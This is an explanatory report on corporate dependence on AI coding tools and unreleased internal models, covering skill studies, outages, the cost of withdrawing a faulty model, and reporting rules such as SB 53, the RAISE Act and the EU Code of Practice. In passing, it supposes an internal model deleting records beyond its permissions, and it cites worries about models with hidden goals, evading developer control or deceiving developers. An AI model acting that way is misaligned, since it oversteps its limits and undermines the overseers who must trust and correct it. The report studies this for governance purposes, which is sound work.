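How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot:

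| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
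| Had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who used AI in the first three ways averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who coded by hand. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

The trial tested whether people learned something new in one sitting. It did not test whether experienced engineers forget what they know, so it is better evidence about junior staff. Because participants took the quiz immediately, it also cannot show what they would remember a year later.

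*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to falling back on a weaker tool. In the study, 54 computer science students programmed a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users did better and finished sooner, but understood their own code much less well. Beginners with agents produced code as accurate as experts did, which hid how little of it they understood.

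The researchers then took the agent away and asked everyone to add features using only the chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better than the others because they had better code to build on, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of that code. The students still preferred agents. A firm that went back to a weaker model might also find that good existing software partly makes up for staff who do not understand it.

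In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) took AI away from participants without warning. In their first experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without an assistant that already had the answers. Those who lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, though wrong answers carried no penalty.

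The first result exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before they got any help, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. People with AI solved 71% of the final problems, and people without it solved 77%. The 61% of people with AI who said they used it mainly to get answers solved 65%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI.

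Two more studies suggest that AI use need not harm skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on teams for elite programming competitions. The Codeforces study is observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the difference.

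These studies lasted from minutes to years, but none compared people who had to use AI with people who chose to. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, developers whose employers require AI use describe its effect on them, and one says, "It's making me dumber for sure." These accounts show that some people blame AI for a loss of skill, but they don't show whether any loss came from the mandate or from the tool itself. Most of Liu's participants took the direct answer though no employer told them to.

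A mandate could still make matters worse by rewarding speed. In Anthropic's trial, people who had AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average, compared with about 25 minutes for those who coded by hand. An employee with a target for AI-written code has another reason to have AI write everything.

Weaker skills mostly increase the total loss, because a released model can do much of the same work as an unreleased one. They can also increase the fallback loss, because an older model usually makes more mistakes, and finding them takes debugging, the skill that suffered most in Anthropic's trial.

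### Smaller teams

A firm with fewer staff has fewer people to take over when AI is unavailable. Suppose ten engineers produce 60 units of work a month by hand, and four engineers with agents produce the same amount. If the firm keeps only four engineers and then withdraws AI, output falls to 24 units, even if nobody has lost any skill. If it instead switches to a released model that is 85% as productive as the unreleased one, output falls to 51. The shortage would last until the firm had hired and trained more engineers, which could take months.

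Meta came closest to this with Project OT, its plan to shrink many teams and give much of their work to agents. Some of the planned teams had only two or three engineers and a designer, according to SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026). A team that small could lose much of its knowledge of a system when one person left.

Meta's own figures suggest that agents were not ready to replace so many people. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, listed four year-on-year increases from Katie Paul's Reuters investigation of the plan, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026):

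| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | 36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | 40% |
| Time staff spent fixing those incidents | 70% |

Estimates of dependence also vary with the output measured. On these figures, if AI caused the whole increase in both measures, a return to earlier levels would mean Meta lost 69% of its current code changes but only 26% of the feature changes that reach users. A company that measured only code changes could therefore overestimate how much its products depend on a model.

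Time spent per incident rose by about a fifth, which could be because fewer people understood the code or because faults were more complicated. Bosworth posted the code and feature figures in early June, about two weeks after the layoffs, so they mostly cover the period before Meta cut its teams.

The case for blaming the mandate is weak here. Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta described Project OT as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority work, including producing training data. By calling off the November cuts, Meta also kept more people who could work without agents. Stan notes that Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind.

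### Deadlines that assume AI

Once managers schedule work around AI-assisted speed, using a weaker model makes projects late. In the worked example, a project scheduled for 13 weeks with the newest model would take a little over 15 weeks with the released model and more than 32 without AI. Staff could avoid the shorter delay by working 47 hours a week instead of 40.

Employees may already be working too many hours to compensate for a weaker model by staying later. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026).

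This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that any schedule was built around an unreleased model. Competition between developers could explain the long hours without any AI mandate. The clearest published target that assumed AI-assisted speed comes from the company in He and colleagues' study. That company depended on released products, so the target could increase its total loss but not its fallback loss.

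### Staff feedback and the in-house model

A mandate could directly widen the gap between an internal model and a released one only through staff feedback. When Meta asks engineers to use MetaCode and correct its mistakes, it gains training data that its competitors lack.

The mandate itself matters here because without it engineers might have used Claude and left MetaCode's faults uncorrected. But there is little evidence beyond Meta's own memo that this made a large difference. The feedback increases dependence only while Meta keeps the model trained on staff corrections for its own staff. If Meta releases that model, customers get the improvement too, and the gap closes again.

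A company can improve an internal tool that runs on another company's model. Amazon steers its engineers towards Kiro, its own coding assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Slashdot. Amazon can use feedback to improve the software around the model. If Kiro failed, engineers could in principle switch to Claude Code and keep using Claude models.

### Developers who do not want to work without AI

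The strongest evidence of reliance comes from a METR experiment that had problems because of it. METR began the experiment in August 2025, after a smaller one found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. It paid 57 developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. They listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

In February 2026, METR announced that it no longer trusted this design to measure the effect of AI (METR 2026). More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

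The results therefore left out the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. The ten developers who had also been in the earlier study took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took about 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that withdrawing AI would cut output per hour by 18% and 4% respectively. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, and the tools have improved since then.

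Developers can be reluctant to work without AI and still be able to. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is still possible. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have refused a dull task that they would have accepted at the old rate.

These developers chose their own work on open-source projects, and METR didn't require them to use AI and wanted them to do part of the work without it. Their resistance is good evidence that people can come to rely on useful tools without a mandate. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and tests in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but that might drive away even more of the people who rely on it most.

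### What happened when models went down

Outages could show how firms cope when they lose access to AI tools entirely, but nobody seems to have measured this properly. On February 24, 2026, users logged more than 4,700 error reports during a Claude outage. A startup founder claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The number of reports shows that the fault was widespread, but the 90% figure does not appear to be based on any measurement.

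Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, on a two-day run of failures, is more informative. Many developers switched to other work. One did so because he thought coding by hand might be slower, which means he could still have coded but preferred to wait. Switching tasks does little harm for an afternoon, but it would stop working after a few weeks, when people had run out of meetings to prepare and documents to read.

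On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini were all practically unreachable for a few hours, according to Monitor's Slovenian report *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). Claude's problems began at 15:23 local time, and Anthropic installed a fix at 18:16. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex had problems from 16:43 to 18:55. The outages overlapped for about an hour and a half, during which an engineer who switched from Claude to Codex would have found Codex failing too.

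All these cases involved released products, and none of the accounts measures how much work people lost. No one appears to have documented ordinary work stopping at Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic because an unreleased model became unavailable. Developers rarely disclose internal disruptions, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that this has never happened. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model in 2026, but withholding a model that staff have not yet built into their work disrupts them less than removing one they use every day.

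### Reasons to expect a small fallback loss

Engineers at Meta and Google often preferred a rival's released model, Claude, to their employer's own tools. Slashdot reported that about 1,500 Amazon employees backed formal adoption of Claude Code in one internal forum thread.

For these engineers the fallback loss could be zero or negative. If an engineer produces 100 units of work with an internal model and 105 with Claude, withdrawing the internal model increases output. The firm could then easily drop a mandate to use the in-house tool. The engineers do depend on Anthropic, but outsiders can test Anthropic's model.

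A developer can also fall back on its own older models, which it can keep running for staff after customers have moved on. Marshall notes that a new best model arrives every few months. A firm that withdrew its newest one would therefore often lose only a few months of progress. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that the choice among current frontier models matters less than the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. If Kus is right, a firm could change the model behind its harness and keep most of its output, once it had checked that the two worked well together.

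Anthropic uses AI heavily without a reported mandate, and the order in He and colleagues' study had a small direct effect. These findings suggest that much of the dependence on AI would remain if firms removed every mandate. Mandates may add to it mainly by bringing in reluctant staff who would otherwise have kept working by hand and could have helped during an outage.

This makes a strong case against the simplest version of the worry, in which a firm orders staff to use AI and soon cannot work without an unreleased model. But most of the evidence comes from models that were already on sale or would be within weeks, so it applies much less to a developer that stops releasing its best models.

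### When dependence on an unreleased model is serious

The fallback loss can become large if only the developer has access to the model, the model is much better than any released one, and staff have not practised working without it.

Internal-only access matters because it removes the easiest fallback, a released model. If a developer gives staff each model two months before customers, outsiders are only two months behind. If it stops releasing its best models, the gap can grow with each new one. Stix and colleagues expect developers to have increasing reason to withhold them. A company that uses its best model to automate AI research can build a better one sooner, and selling that model would give competitors some of the same advantage. They think companies may keep a growing number of their most capable systems internal, possibly for as long as the systems are in use.

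If the gap in the worked example were wider, with the released model supporting an output of 50 instead of 85 and the other numbers unchanged, the fallback loss would rise from 15% to 50%. The total loss would still be 60%, so a firm that tracked only its overall reliance on AI would see no change.

The gap also varies by task, which a company-wide average would hide. Mythos Preview was a large advance in cyberattack abilities, and Anthropic said staff had used it widely in the later stages of its development, according to Charnock and colleagues. Going back to a released model might have set a security researcher back a great deal but made little difference to a lawyer reviewing contracts.

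Google's models trained on its private code are the closest known example of models permanently restricted to a company's own staff. Nobody outside Google knows how much better they are than a general model at working with Google's code. Google's engineers can now also use Claude, which gives them some practice with an alternative.

Practice is the condition a firm can change most easily. It could pick some teams at random, have them use the best released model for two weeks, and compare their finished work with that of other teams. This would measure how much work suffers when staff fall back on a released model, and show which instructions, tests and permissions need fixing before an emergency. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives its researchers a little of this practice, but they go back to a model they were using days earlier. They would learn more from a trial held after several months, once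 they had built their work around the new model.

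## What dependence does to safety decisions and what firms must disclose

Engineers at a frontier developer might find that the unreleased model they use every day sometimes deletes records it has no permission to touch. The developer could keep using the model while it works on a repair, restrict it to tasks where the fault can do little harm, or withdraw it. Withdrawal would disrupt very little if staff had only started using the model last week. But if hundreds of teams have built their work around it, the developer has to weigh a disruption that is certain against a danger it can only estimate.

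### The price of withdrawing a model

Much of the price depends on the fallback loss, the share of output a firm loses when staff go back to the best released model:

price = fallback loss × value of a week's output × weeks until the repair

Suppose a week's output is worth $100 million, the repair takes four weeks, and the fault could cause $1 billion of harm in that time. A firm that compares only expected costs will withdraw the model if the chance of harm is above 40%, because the expected harm then exceeds the $400 million of lost output.

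| | Fallback loss of 15% | Fallback loss of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Price of withdrawal | $60 million | $200 million |
| Chance of harm that justifies withdrawal | Above 6% | Above 20% |
| The same, if the firm would also miss a launch worth $100 million | Above 16% | Above 30% |
| The same, with no launch at stake, if the firm ignores half the harm because outsiders would suffer it | Above 12% | Above 40% |

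If engineers at two firms find the same fault in a model and put the chance of harm at 10%, the firms can still make different decisions. The firm that would lose less by switching to its fallback, and has no launch at stake, withdraws the model, while the firm that would lose more keeps using it.

Restricting the model costs less than replacing it everywhere. If the fault matters only in the fifth of the work that touches live systems, the firm can switch just that work to the released model. With a fallback loss of 15%, this lowers the cost from $60 million to $12 million. The restriction is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1.2%, provided it removes the danger completely. Tighter limits may still be unwelcome. At OpenAI, for example, they could conflict with the goal of agents that seldom need extra permissions.

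Rivals keep working during the repair. Four weeks at a 15% loss puts a firm 0.6 weeks behind where it would have been, and four weeks at 50% puts it two weeks behind. A developer with a three-month lead would keep most of it in either case. But a repair that takes half a year at a 50% loss would set the developer back 13 weeks and erase the lead. Competition should therefore matter most when nobody knows how to fix the fault.

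Much of this is still argument, because the public evidence covers only some of the steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff use unreleased models for ordinary work | Observed at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Withdrawing one would cost a lot of work | Argued, since no developer appears to have published a figure |
| Deadlines make managers reluctant to withdraw it | Argued |
| Rivals' progress makes caution expensive | Partly observed, since Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" but went ahead with it |
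| A developer kept a faulty model in use because staff relied on it | No documented case |

Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay of one model's full internal deployment both apply early, when caution causes little disruption. They don't show what Anthropic would do about a model its staff had relied on for months.

### How broad use can make a firm safer

Heavy staff use also has a safety benefit, because it can reveal faults before customers get the model. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks. If 100 testers run 20 tasks each, there is about an 18% chance that any of them will see it. If 5,000 employees do the same in a day, the fault will appear about ten times. Employees also bring work that testers might not think of, such as a badly scanned contract or a program that nobody has touched for 15 years.

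Someone still has to notice the fault, which is harder when agents produce more than people can read, as they already do at Anthropic. Each of those ten appearances also happens in real work, so the firm may lose records before it learns that its model deletes them.

Testing a model before staff depend on it can reduce this problem. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for harmful behaviour before wide internal deployment, according to Charnock and colleagues. A day of tests can catch common faults while the model is still easy to withdraw. It will miss many rare ones, but a developer could look for those by giving the model to 50 employees, then 500, then everyone. Requiring all staff to use the newest model immediately would rule out this gradual release.

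Broad use also gives many employees first-hand knowledge of a model's faults. If only a small safety team has seen a problem, executives can dismiss it as the team's opinion. That is harder when thousands of employees have seen it, some of whom may talk to outsiders.

### What staff told Axios

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The story draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge of what release would mean said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

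Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the two companies' staff, so "many employees" is imprecise. One version of the headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which is a stronger claim than doubting that they are safe to release now. The fear about profits is a judgement of executives' motives and does not establish that anyone has overruled a safety warning to keep staff working.

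The debate is relevant to dependence because one option was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the models would still operate inside the company, where they may have access to its code and research. The fallback loss would also grow, so the company would lose more by withdrawing a model that turned out to be dangerous.

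Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. If releases slowed without limits on internal use, staff would have more time to come to rely on each model before outsiders could test it.

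### The argument for rules on internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* made the case for governing internal use in April 2025, before most of the mandates existed. Stix and colleagues argued that policymakers were concentrating on released products, although developers would use their most advanced systems internally first. They worried most that a company might use a model with hidden goals to automate AI research and lose control of it, or might gain enormous economic and political power without the public noticing.

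One paper looked at how other industries handle dangerous things before sale, including biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides and experimental aircraft. Common safeguards were risk assessments, confidential reporting to authorities and limits on who may handle the material. A laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen, for example, can't exempt itself from safety rules by promising never to sell it.

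Stix and colleagues made five main recommendations to AI companies:

- Extend safety policies to internal use, and test models for hidden goals before staff get them.
- Decide who may use an advanced internal model and for what, with different levels of access.
- Set up a team to supervise internal deployment and a board to oversee the decisions.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment begins.
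- Plan with governments for emergencies that the other measures fail to prevent.

The recommendation on access conflicts most directly with a mandate, because it bases access on who needs the model, while a mandate is based on the assumption that everyone should use AI. A company could follow both by requiring all staff to use a released model and restricting the unreleased one to people who need it. The supervising team would also need to be independent of managers whose deadlines depend on the model.

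### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and directly addresses internal use. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

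Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. A model that occasionally deletes the wrong records would probably not qualify, even if the deletions caused serious disruption.

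Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But most incidents count as critical only if they cause physical injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore debate for weeks whether to withdraw a model without having to report anything.

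SB 53 doesn't address whether staff have to use AI. Its closest provision requires the framework to cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". An order for all engineers to use an unreleased model would surely lead to extensive use, so it ought to trigger that review. But the law doesn't define "extensively", and a company whose staff adopt a model gradually may never make a clear decision that would trigger the review.

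SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a new model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model for its own staff never has to publish a report. The law's duties on internal use also apply only to a developer's own models, so Microsoft would not have to cover its engineers' use of Claude.

Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's safety framework. However, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to withdraw any model with a certain fault, managers could not lawfully abandon that promise when withdrawal became inconvenient. But $1 million is small beside the $60 million price in the example above, so a single penalty would be a weak deterrent.

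SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who uses the model all day but has no safety role is outside this group. General state law still protects engineers who report violations, but a model may be dangerous without any law being broken. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility for SB 53's protections. The narrow coverage weakens the safety case for broad staff use, because most of the people with first-hand knowledge of the model lack those protections.

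GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check it. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on adding mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). His office announced next steps on mandatory standards on November 18 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). An auditor inside the company could see how much work depends on a model. A kill switch would make the model technically easy to stop, but would not reduce the work lost when it stopped.

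### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

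Large developers will send summaries of internal risk every three months to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office must approve any other schedule, whereas in California the company only has to communicate its schedule in writing. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate (2026).

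The RAISE Act doesn't mention staff-use expectations either, and it has no section on whistleblowers. But the new office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to ask how much of a developer's work depends on an unreleased model, without a new law. If a developer objected that dependence is a business matter, the office could answer that it affects how quickly the company would stop using a dangerous model.

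Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI that covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's Code of Practice and the AI Act

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It binds only companies that sign it, but other developers of the most advanced models have to show compliance another way.

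Signatories to the Code report to the European Commission's AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, they should describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Maheshwari and colleagues note that "use" in the Code's glossary includes use by the signatory itself. Other measures require signatories to justify in detail why they accept the model's risks, describe their security measures, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

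Measure 7.1 comes closer to addressing dependence than anything in the two American laws, because it covers use as well as risk. A company answering fully might state that a model writes most of the code for training its successor. But it could also write "software development and research assistance", which would be true of a model that staff occasionally consult and of one they can't work without. The measure also doesn't require companies to disclose whether employees have a choice about using the model.

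It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers internal deployment. Pistillo sets out several arguments that it does. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service as well as to those that sell them, and giving a system to one's own staff may count as putting it into service. The Act also applies to deployers based in the EU, and to some companies based elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. On that last argument, a model run only in California could fall under the Act if colleagues in Dublin used its output.

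Two exceptions might cover a developer's internal use of its own models. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A developer could argue that its staff are researchers and that their use of an unreleased model counts as extended testing.

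A broad mandate would make that argument harder to defend. If lawyers use a model to review contracts and salespeople use it to prepare for calls, research is no longer its sole purpose, and months of ordinary office work are hard to describe as testing. Requiring everyone to use an unreleased model could therefore bring it within the Act, even though the Act doesn't mention mandates. This is an inference from the wording, and the question remains open. Pistillo thinks the provisions can be reconciled by giving each its most plausible meaning.

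### Two proposals for what to report

Both American laws let companies decide most of what goes into a report on internal use. Two groups of researchers tried to fill that gap in 2026. Charnock and colleagues wrote an academic paper with questions about models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Maheshwari and colleagues wrote a reporting guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Under the guide, each report is an argument that the model is acceptably safe, and it covers whether a model or a rogue employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm.

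Neither group set out to measure dependence, but several of their items would help to reveal it.

| Item to report | Proposed by | What it would reveal about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that internal models perform | Both | Which work would slow down or stop |
| How long models run without human steering: seconds, minutes, hours or days | Charnock and colleagues | How much of a task staff hand over |
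| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Charnock and colleagues | Whether people still follow how the next model is made |
| How much AI-written code enters production without human review | Maheshwari and colleagues | How much code staff may not understand |
| Spending on running models for AI research, compared with researchers' salaries | Maheshwari and colleagues | How far the company has shifted from people to AI |
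| Performance of AI alone, people alone and both together on matched research tasks | Maheshwari and colleagues | How much output would remain without AI |
| AI's part in approving training runs, dividing up computing power and clearing models for deployment | Maheshwari and colleagues | Whether safety decisions themselves rely on a model |

The comparison on matched tasks is the most useful because it would estimate the total loss. Adding a group that works with the best released model would measure the fallback loss too. The other items are indirect. For example, a model might run for days without supervision on work that an older model could do just as well.

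The two proposals also cover different models. Maheshwari and colleagues focus on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, which suits the question of unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues use a broader definition that includes released models. This would give a fuller picture of how a company works, but it could hide how much of that work needs a model nobody else has.

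Maheshwari and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues agree that companies should report at least every three months, but differ on what should prompt an earlier report. Maheshwari and colleagues would give a company 14 days to send an update after a change that undermines its previous safety argument. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report new sensitive uses, even when that argument still holds. Their rule would probably reveal growing dependence sooner, because dependence can grow through many small uses without any obvious change in the model.

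Because companies may resist a long list of disclosures, Charnock and colleagues chose four priorities: how capabilities differ from those of public models, how much of the training pipeline humans review, what safeguards exist, and how the company monitors and responds to worrying behaviour. The first two would give some information about dependence. The four priorities leave out the models' tasks and how long they run unsupervised. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, which would be a simple warning sign, but gave it lower priority.

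Neither proposal covers whether staff must use a model. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies list prohibited uses, and adding required uses would be a small change. Companies could also report when they last had staff work without the newest model, and what happened.

### Secrecy and burden

Companies have reasonable objections to such reports. The share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a firm's research strategy, and competitors who saw a sudden rise might speed up their own research. A description of where models work in the training process might give away a method. Reporting low rates of human review could embarrass the company or attract regulators. Attackers could also use figures on dependence to identify which system to disable.

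Both groups would deal with this mainly by giving the public a summary and giving regulators or independent evaluators the details in confidence. Charnock and colleagues also suggest publishing some facts after a short delay and giving computing figures in a form that shows trends without exact amounts. Maheshwari and colleagues would put information about defences against rogue employees in a separate confidential annex. These measures address worries about trade secrets and attackers well, but they don't remove the fear of embarrassment in front of a regulator. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to disclose could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely.

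Confidential reports are also hard to check, because a company that understates its reliance on a model may be the only one with the data to prove it. Outside access helps, and Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 risk assessment in which METR could use the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But testing a model doesn't show how many teams depend on it, so an assessment of dependence would also need usage records and interviews with staff.

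The burden of reporting is uncertain. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and what they do, but they did not estimate how much work that would be. Maheshwari and colleagues would let companies reuse recent tests and write short reports when little has changed. Companies that rank staff by tokens or count AI-written code already have some of the data in their usage records. Measuring how much a company would lose by falling back from its newest model would take more effort, because some teams would have to work without that model for a while. But a company that has never measured this loss will have to guess at it when it finds a serious fault and must decide whether to withdraw a model.
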